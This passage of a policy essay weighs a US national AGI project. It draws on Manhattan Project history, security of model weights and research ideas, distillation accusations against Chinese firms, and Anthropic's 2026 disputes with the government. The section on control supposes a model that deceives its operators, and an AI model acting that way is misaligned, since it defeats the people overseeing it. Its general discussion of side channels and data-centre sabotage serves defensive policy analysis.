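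Outsiders have little chance of settling the question at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers had access to that evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it. A secret national project would probably disclose even less to outsiders.

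The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out anything like the tenfold acceleration that Aschenbrenner expects by 2028. Such an acceleration would affect some kinds of alignment research more than others, and the tasks left to people would limit the overall pace. If those tasks made up a quarter of the work, alignment research could go at most four times as fast. If capability research went ten times as fast, a year would bring ten years' worth of progress in capability and at most four in alignment. Capability research may also have slow parts, which would narrow the difference.

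Alignment research may progress more slowly on failures that take longer to test. In the August trial, each method needed only half an hour of training, so five agents could test about 150 methods in two days. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when an agent works for days. If each test took two days, the same five agents could finish only five in that time. Like Aschenbrenner, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

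Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common capability limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with a record of the loss of his company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, given how uncertain alignment is. But he warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Loss is measured before the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a project could respect the limit and still build a much more capable system. A national project would also have to stop at each limit even while its leaders believed that China was catching up.

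## What the wartime Manhattan Project shows about secrecy and fear of a rival

The leaders of the original Manhattan Project kept racing after their rival had given up. Spies copied their most important design, and their monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. This history is relevant to the premises about a racing rival, better secrecy and decisive advantage.

President Roosevelt reserved atomic policy for a small committee of senior officials. From September 1942 an Army general, Leslie Groves, ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of the American programme up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion (about $30 billion in 2016 prices), equal to nine days of American war spending. At its peak in 1944 the programme took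 0.4 per cent of GDP and employed about 125,000 people. Most of the money went on producing the explosive material. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which mainly separated uranium, took 60 per cent of the budget, and Los Alamos 4 per cent.

### The race with Germany

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, urged the British government in 1940 to build a bomb, arguing that the best reply to a German one would be a counter-threat. They had good reason to worry. Germany had started a secret project in April 1939, and its physicists worked out in 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 the German physicists were about three months ahead of the Americans in reactor experiments. Ord notes that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a much larger bomb project.

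Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in the same year that Groves took charge of building one. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian recounts how Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. The programme lost priority and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

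The Allies did not know this, partly because they spied surprisingly little on the German programme. Groves eventually sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies. The team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

Until then, ignorance had made the Americans more afraid. After their own reactor worked in December 1942, some of them reasoned that Germany might have had one for years and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 leading physicists were studying which isotopes would make the best poison, in case the United States needed such a weapon too. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to use one.

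Work on the bomb continued after the news from Strasbourg. The government had already spent more than half the money, and the United States was still at war with Japan. Officials hoped the bomb would make an invasion of Japan unnecessary, and some also wanted to impress the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls that a terrible reason to use the bomb.

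Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, did leave. In *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about his life, he says he doubted from the beginning that the German threat justified his work there, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned, towards the end of 1944, that they had abandoned their project long before. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog on the history of the Pugwash movement, he was the only project scientist to leave on moral grounds, and security officers compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying. The American authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to an archive's description of an interview with him, held by Digital Commonwealth.

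Between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the bomb, and Ord thinks some of them might have stopped if they had known that Germany was not close to building one. Secrecy kept this information from the people most likely to act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes two safeguards for an AGI project that the wartime project lacked: a division that tracks rivals' actual progress and a standing option to abandon the race.

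Better intelligence could also have sped up the race. Ord points out that accurate reports on Germany before 1942 would probably have made the Americans hurry, and that the Germans would very likely have expanded their own project if they had known about the American one. He also thinks it was reasonable to race Germany given the evidence at the time. But a project started for a good reason can continue after that reason no longer applies, and an AGI project might do the same if China turned out not to be racing.

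### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea and burn the planet. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. At least for this risk and this enemy, Compton rejected the premise that losing is worse than the risk of racing. Further calculations soon persuaded Teller and the others that ignition could not happen.

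In 1959 Compton described a less absolute rule to the novelist Pearl Buck. He told her that the project would have stopped if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. The figure is therefore doubtful, though people often cite it as the risk the project accepted.

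Ord objects that nobody outside the project checked the work, and that the scientists who did it wanted the bomb for their country. He compares it with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The Los Alamos scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. An estimate of three in a million means little if there is a one in a hundred chance that the calculation behind it is wrong. A secret AGI project would have the same difficulty judging its own alignment work, with no settled physics to calculate from.

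### Compartmentalization and the spies

Groves relied on compartmentalization, the rule that people should know only what they need for their own job. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were helping to make a bomb. In principle, a spy in one compartment can steal only a small part of the secret. But the bomb's designers had to solve problems that crossed several fields, and Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos be able to discuss them fairly freely.

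The designers' hardest problem was the plutonium bomb. Plutonium made in a reactor contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction too early unless the material comes together extremely fast. They solved this with implosion, in which shaped explosive charges called lenses squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, and a device at its centre, the initiator, starts the reaction.

At least three people at Los Alamos passed parts of this design to the Soviet Union:

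- Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had already been sending the Soviets British secrets, arrived with the British team in August 1944. He handed over very detailed documents on the whole bomb.
- Theodore Hall, an American physicist, described the implosion bomb and ways to purify plutonium in October 1944.
- David Greenglass, an American machinist who worked on the lenses, gave details of the lenses and the initiator in September 1945.

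Soviet scientists could check one spy's account against another's. Holloway says their first bomb was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb, because they were under pressure to build one quickly. A fourth spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only 74 years after the war, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

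Fences and guards were of little use against spies who had permission to be inside. Soviet recruiters seldom offered money because they found that appeals to the good of the world worked better. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time, which made it easier for the spies to justify their actions.

Secrecy also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because well-known names no longer appeared in the scientific journals. After the war Groves published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, to set limits on what scientists could discuss. Its first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut down a reactor. The second version omitted the sentence, and Soviet readers who compared the two learned that the subject was important.

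### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Most estimates of the time the spies saved are between one and two years. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in 1943 instead of 1945. When a film-maker asked Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, about Fuchs, he allowed "one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). *Catching Fuchs*, a review in History Today, cites a recent estimate that Fuchs alone saved six months to two years. A Carnegie Corporation of New York profile of Holloway (1995) reports that he believes the secrets saved months or even years.

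Spying is usually estimated to have sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, so with perfect security the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of about four. This was a serious loss, but the monopoly would have been short anyway. Soviet physicists had calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, and Holloway thinks they could have built one without the stolen secrets, though more slowly.

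A lack of uranium also held back the Soviet project. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, estimated that the find brought forward his first reactor by a year. By the lower estimates of what spying contributed, this one find may have saved about as much time as all the spying did.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for the premise that a national project would keep secrets better. The wartime government put its laboratory in the desert and controlled its workers' mail and travel, but it still failed to keep its central design secret. Ord infers that the key ideas of an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak within about two months to two years. He concludes that researchers have to work on safety from the start, because the project may have almost no lead in which to do it later. This is a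 direct problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, though he wants much tighter security than Los Alamos had.

No security could have hidden the most valuable information, that the bomb worked. Before Hiroshima, a government had to risk huge sums on a weapon that might be impossible. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin turned a small research effort into the Soviet state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, even though the country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. An American AGI that visibly transformed the economy or the armed forces would give China the same kind of proof that the technology works.

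### Four years of monopoly

American leaders misjudged how long they had. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects their forecasts for a Soviet bomb.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years in normal peacetime conditions |
| Szilard | October 1945 | About 6 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy |
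| Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 5 years |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The people with the most secret information tended to be the furthest off in estimating how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Groves knew that his organization controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy could not manage such a large project. He was right about the main obstacles, but he did not foresee how hard Stalin would drive the country to overcome them, or that a determined search would turn up plenty of uranium. Officials could make the same mistake if they estimated a lead over China from its present shortage of chips.

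Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless the two were firmly allied. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly proposed a preventive war in August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, and the Truman administration disowned his speech.

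The government also tried diplomacy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the mines onward. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. It abstained when the UN's atomic commission endorsed the plan that December, and its opposition in the Security Council ended any chance of adoption.

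The Baruch Plan resembles the settlement that Aschenbrenner would offer China. In both, the country in the lead promises to share the benefits if its rival accepts controls. Stalin had little reason to agree, since he expected to have his own bomb within a few years. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin made it a priority to show he could not be intimidated, so that the Americans would gain nothing diplomatically from their monopoly. Stalin said in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin.

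An earlier approach to the Soviets might have gone better. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling them about the bomb before using it, and he persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill refused. Ord thinks there was little to lose, since Soviet spies had already obtained the secrets. Holloway once shared Bohr's hopes but came to believe Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. He still thinks an open statement to Stalin in 1945 could have reduced some of the distrust.

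People who would trust the United States with a lead can point out that it held the world's only atomic bombs for four years and did not attack the country it feared most. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the West was "not inclined" to exploit its window of opportunity through preventive war or risky expansion. People as senior as Groves argued to the government for preventive war, and it never adopted the idea, which is real evidence about American conduct.

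But the United States also lacked the means to win such a war easily. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and most of its army had demobilized. Holloway describes a later Russian study which found that even the 1,000 or so fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have defeated the Soviet Union. By 1957 the United States had far more powerful hydrogen bombs and could have destroyed the Soviet Union, but by then the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence of how the United States would behave if victory were easy.

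Doubters have the stronger argument about lasting order. The Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on a weapon of unprecedented power, but the United States still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. The monopoly brought no settlement and did not stop the Soviet programme, and an arms race followed. Supporters can reply that the atomic bomb never gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that superintelligence would. That may be true, but then they cannot cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a crash programme secures dominance.

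### Where the analogy breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that critics often object to the comparison because the two fields differ, but argues that it can inform policy even when the technologies differ greatly. The differences mostly weaken the case for modeling a national AGI project on the wartime Manhattan Project.

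The bomb had a clear specification, which AGI still lacks, and a successful test would be unmistakable. Even so, Gordin notes that forecasts of the Soviet bomb went wrong partly because people meant different things by "having" one, such as a first test or a usable stockpile. He sees the same problem in forecasts of AGI.

Companies also had a different role in the Manhattan Project than they have in AI. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post points out that Chrysler and DuPont worked on the bomb as contractors to a government that was plainly in charge. In AI, private companies invest most of the money and own the intellectual property. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, concludes that the analogy therefore "breaks down rather quickly". Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, still sees a use for the institutions that the Manhattan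 Project left behind, which are now part of the Department of Energy.

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that they have become common in government. In February 2025, for example, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of a few AI companies, who can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. But a missile does its damage within the hour, while a released model does harm later, through the many people who misuse it. Releasing a model also gives the public a powerful capability that can be improved, which has no equivalent in nuclear weapons.

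Gibbons finds the analogy useful where it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. That danger applies to a national project as well as to the companies. If the government took AGI away from company executives and followed the nuclear model of command, the president alone would make the final decision. Gibbons also wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme to beat China would make that time harder to find.

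For secrecy, the most important difference between the Manhattan Project and an AGI project is how much work a thief would still have to do. Fuchs stole design work from Los Alamos, which accounted for 4 per cent of the project's cost. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium, which took until 1949. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

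## The Gladstone plan and whether a central project would stop espionage

The case for a national project assumes that it would keep its secrets better than private companies do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what that would take. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, former special forces operators, former government hackers and data centre builders. They concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. They wrote that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure.

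### Whether the United States really has no lead

The Harrises argue that a breakthrough in California could reach China's armed forces before it reaches the Pentagon, because American intelligence agencies may not spy on American companies but Chinese agencies can. Some of the security specialists they interviewed expected China to wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, then copy its work, sabotage its computers and let Chinese companies finish development.

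Readers can check little of the evidence because most of the sources are anonymous and many technical details are redacted. Gladstone could also gain business if the government took its advice, and the Harrises repeatedly offer private briefings. Their most specific source, a former OpenAI researcher, described one flaw that could expose the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights unnoticed. He said both went unrepaired for months. Insiders had told the Harrises during an earlier investigation that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights. The public cases they cite, including Chinese hackers' phishing emails to OpenAI staff and the theft of an encryption key from Microsoft, don't confirm this.

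China plausibly has an informant or network access at each laboratory, but Harris and Harris think the government should assume much more, that China knows all the laboratories' research secrets. They concede in a footnote that a country with more computing power could stay ahead even after a theft, because it could get more out of the same model. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the United States has a lead it could lose very quickly.

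### Why a secure data centre takes years

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined five security levels that people in AI security now use widely. Each level describes the protection a company needs against a stronger class of attacker than the one before. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 could stop the operations those powers care about most. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. Harris and Harris think a superintelligence project would need level 5.

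The Harrises found that existing data centres fall far short of the security a central project would need, partly because of where the equipment comes from. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that a saboteur could use as back doors, and some data centre components have no supplier outside China. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors temperature and power, keeps running when the server is off and has direct access to the hardware. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 per cent of these chips, and the Harrises expect Chinese intelligence to target it. A former intelligence official told them that the only sure defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed part. Moving that chain to America or its allies would take years.

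Another problem is side channels, the signals that equipment gives off by accident, such as radio waves, sound or changes in power use. The Harrises watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from the power its hardware used. They think some states may be able to extract a model's weights directly this way, but the evidence is redacted. Doubters point to the amount of data involved. Leading models' weights take up terabytes, according to RAND. At a thousand bits a second, a side channel would take about 250 years to leak a terabyte, but only a quarter of a second to leak a 256-bit encryption key. The greater danger is probably that a spy gets the key this way and then copies the weights by a faster route.

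Defences against side channels affect a data centre's design, because engineers have to shield rooms and keep servers away from the walls. Several teams studying whether they could convert existing data centres provisionally concluded that they could not. A new data centre can take well over a year to build. A large gas-fired power plant takes five to seven years, or just over two if the government removes the delays in permits and supplies.

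An AI security expert told the Harrises that even level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years. On that estimate, a project that started in December 2026 would reach level 4 in mid-2028 at the earliest, and level 5 later. Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029, so the most sensitive research could begin before the project had a secure place to do it. The estimate dates from 2025, and laboratories that have improved their security since then may need less time. Supporters can also treat the delay as a reason to start building now, as the Harrises do.

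### What the Harrises would do

Harris and Harris propose building new data centres far from cities and involving the intelligence agencies in the design from the start. The government would guarantee purchases of American-made components and set up faster, more thorough background checks. It would also regularly warn laboratories about threats, and its National Security Agency (NSA) would help test their defences. They also want an offensive counterintelligence team to hunt for spies and disrupt China's own AI projects. Such a team would make the project more threatening to China and give China another reason to attack.

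Much of this plan could go ahead without a merger, and the Harrises recommend securing the laboratories whether or not a national project follows. Most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run frontier AI research well from day to day, so the Harrises favour a partnership with the companies, probably under the Department of Energy, in which the government would supervise security, control and the chain of command. Their plan makes a stronger case for government help with security than for a single central laboratory.

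Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that even a well-protected project's energy use would give it away. China would know where to look and could combine sabotage with theft. A former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of one $2 billion data centre, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. A project that lost its secure site would have to stop work or continue at a less secure one. The Harrises say a few hundred thousand dollars would prevent that particular attack, but a rival could look for other ways to attack.

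### Theft of model weights

RAND identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Government custody could help against many of these attacks. Intelligence agencies know about attack methods that they keep secret from companies, and they have experience running classified sites. Companies also usually have to keep their models online for customers, which makes the weights harder to isolate. A central project could do without customers and keep its weights on a completely separate network.

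A company could do the same with a model it had not released, and governments can help several companies reach a high level of security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to work out how to reach level 5, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in May. The National Institute of Standards and Technology followed with draft guidance for AI data centres in general, which the law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, proposes a rapid national effort to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. These are plans and standards, and a company could still find level 5 too expensive to build on its own, but the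 government could pay for the protection without merging the laboratories.

### Theft of research ideas

Ideas are harder to guard than model weights because nobody can keep them in one place. The same idea may exist in code, in documents and in several researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable are simple enough to leak in a phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways to obtain them. The 20 experts consulted for the report thought that even weak attackers could exploit careless or disloyal staff.

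Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to roughly a third each year, so a rival whose methods were a year out of date could steal the missing ideas and train an equally good model with a third of the chips it would otherwise need. The ideas would also improve the models it trained afterwards, though it would still need enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use them. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some single ideas could make training ten times as efficient and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

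The clearest known case involved an insider. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A government project might catch such a person sooner by monitoring its staff more closely, but it would still have to give its engineers access to secrets.

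Protecting ideas at the two highest levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define would require staff to work in isolated buildings, pass government-standard vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help, which is a good argument for state involvement. But the main defence is compartmentalization, which would stop researchers from sharing results freely, and that sharing is one of the main reasons to merge the laboratories.

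The United States would also have to decide whether to admit foreign-born researchers to the project. A senior researcher at one laboratory told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, admitting only people born in America would exclude more than half of these researchers. There is no figure for how much that would slow research. If it slowed the project by 30%, ten months of work would produce seven months of progress, which would use up a three-month lead. Some of the excluded researchers might also go to work for a rival.

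The Harrises do not recommend such a rule. They say Chinese intelligence pressures researchers, including some American citizens, through relatives and property in China, and they want the project to check for such ties. They would also expand an existing programme that lets national laboratories hire foreigners, because they accept that the project needs foreign talent. Case-by-case checks make more sense than a test of birthplace, which Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two of the Los Alamos spies, would have passed. But the checks would have to improve. One expert told the Harrises that they may miss a criminal record from a county where the person used to live.

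### Distillation through public access

Distillation requires only access to the stronger model's answers, not a break-in. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale": DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI say the companies have extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies went through resellers that hide the customer's identity and bought subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They call distillation the core of these companies' AI development and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

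Some of the agencies' dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the period wrong.

Anthropic's figures are more precise. According to Just Security, the company disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have looked like ordinary busy customers. This helps explain why the agencies want AI companies to compare records. The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers suspected distillers receive, so the data is less useful for training.

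China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that distillation was a common and neutral technique, that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation, though she had not read the American reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry mostly defended distillation in general and did not answer the specific allegations. Distillation is common, but that does not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

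These campaigns are also evidence against the claim that China already has everything. A company that had the weights of Claude or GPT would have little reason to collect billions of tokens from those models through false accounts. Chinese intelligence might have stolen weights and kept them from companies to hide the theft, but then the theft would be doing little for China's AI industry.

A national project could stop outsiders from distilling its models by not letting them use the models. This would be its clearest gain in secrecy. But a private company can also withhold its models, and doing so would leave the project without customers. Harris and Harris hope to repay private investors by selling models that the project considers safe to release. Chinese companies could then try to distil those.

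### Publication and departing staff

Researchers also spread capability by publishing papers and changing jobs. The United States benefits from this too. The Harrises say three techniques DeepSeek published with its V3 model made training more than ten times as efficient. A government could classify its own project's discoveries, but it could not stop universities and foreign companies from publishing theirs. Secrecy would delay the spread of a method only until other researchers found it independently.

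Researchers who leave take a great deal of knowledge with them. The founder of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had been a senior executive at its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. TSMC alleged in lawsuits in 2003 and 2004 that he and several other early SMIC employees had stolen its secrets. China has reportedly tried to prevent similar losses in AI, with DeepSeek requiring some employees to hand over their passports. An American project could restrict its staff's travel and make them sign secrecy agreements, but it would have more trouble controlling how they used their knowledge after they left. Strict conditions might also deter some people from joining, though Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best researchers would accept the conditions because they regard superintelligence as a calling.

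### One large target or several smaller ones

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought expect that merging the laboratories would, other things being equal, make model weights harder to steal. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It could also spend more on security than any one company and would have closer access to the government's best defences.

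Hadshar and Davidson doubt that other things would be equal. A single national project would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and with more effort. It could also grow to have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. They cannot tell whether the better protection would outweigh the stronger attacks. They think centralization is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and would have the strongest motive.

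As an invented example, suppose that each attempt to steal weights from the separate companies has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, and that China and a criminal gang each make ten attempts. Each then has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose that a central project halves the chance per attempt, and China responds by making 20 attempts while the gang still makes ten. China's overall chance is still about 40 per cent, while the gang's falls to 22 per cent.

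In an online discussion of the essay, one reader replied that separate companies are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that each additional company adds people who might talk. If four companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their weights, the chance of at least one loss would be 34 per cent. A central project could then be three times as likely as any one company to lose its weights and still be slightly safer than the four together. This argument is strongest when the companies' models are about equally good, because a thief gains less if the company with the weakest security has an older model.

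The same reader doubted that the government would be able and willing to secure several projects well. Hadshar and Davidson think it might be, because it wants to keep model weights from China, and companies would have a strong financial reason to meet strict standards if they had to meet them to stay in business. The work on level 5 since their essay appeared gives their view some support.

Another reader objected that the essay compares the two arrangements at the same date, when it should compare them at the same level of capability. If pooling computing power made a central project faster, the project would reach dangerous capabilities sooner and have less time to build its defences. Level 4 security alone could take two years or more, so the lost time could cancel much of the benefit of better protection. The project could wait for its security to catch up, but it would then lose some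 of the speed that justified the merger.

The government's record is mixed. RAND names several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, and the New York Times reported that leaks had shaken the NSA "to its core". Harris and Harris consider the Department of Energy the most likely home for a national project, but they cite a 2020 report that hackers had breached the agency within it that is responsible for nuclear weapons. These cases show that government custody alone would not make a project safe. They do not show that companies would do better, since RAND also lists breaches at Google and Microsoft, and intelligence agencies attract the most capable attackers.

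### Which leaks centralization would reduce

| Channel | What a central project could change | What would remain | Relevant figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Fewer sites, isolated networks, state protection | Insiders, compromised parts, stronger attacks | At least 18 to 24 months to reach level 4 |
| Theft of ideas | Vetting, monitoring and compartments | Conversation and memory | A year's ideas can cut the chips needed by two thirds |
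| Distillation | Nobody outside could use the model | Copying of any model on sale | Over 16 million exchanges by three companies |
| Publication and departures | Classified research, limits on travel | Outside research and what former staff remember | No useful estimate |

Centralization would reduce distillation the most, because outsiders could not use the model to copy it. Weights would probably be better protected too, though neither Harris and Harris nor Hadshar and Davidson estimate by how much, and China might respond by trying harder to steal them. Ideas would continue to leak unless the project accepted restrictions that would slow it down. The premise that centralization improves secrecy is therefore plausible for some channels, but a government could get much of the benefit by securing several companies and keeping their most capable models off the market.

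The case for a central project could become stronger as AI systems take over more of the research. A project would then need fewer people, so it could vet them more carefully and exclude more candidates. More of its secrets would be inside machines it could isolate. But the weights would be far more valuable to a thief, so the project would have to finish its secure buildings before it reached that stage.

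## The 2026 disputes over who controls Anthropic's models

Guards and isolated networks can stop a rival from copying an AI system, but they do not make it behave as its owners intend. The argument for a national project also assumes that putting the government in charge keeps the system controllable. Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 give some idea of what government control of a leading model involves.

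### Three meanings of control

Control can mean legal authority to give orders to the people who build and run a system. It can mean physical custody of the computers and model weights, which lets the holder decide who uses the system and when to switch it off. It can also be technical, meaning the ability to make the system do what its operators intend, including in untested situations.

A national project would give the state legal authority and custody. The government could employ the researchers, classify their work and guard the data centre. But technical control depends on progress in alignment, and changing the owner does not produce that progress. A government could command every engineer, hold every copy of the weights and still have a system that deceived its operators. Custody would then help only if the operators noticed the deception in time and could still switch the system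 off.

Supporters therefore have to claim that a state would use its authority and custody to get technical control more reliably than a company would, for example by ordering more tests or halting a dangerous training run.

### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how those two prohibitions led to a lawsuit.

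In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them partly on grounds of technical control, saying that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance and that giving up the limits would betray its values.

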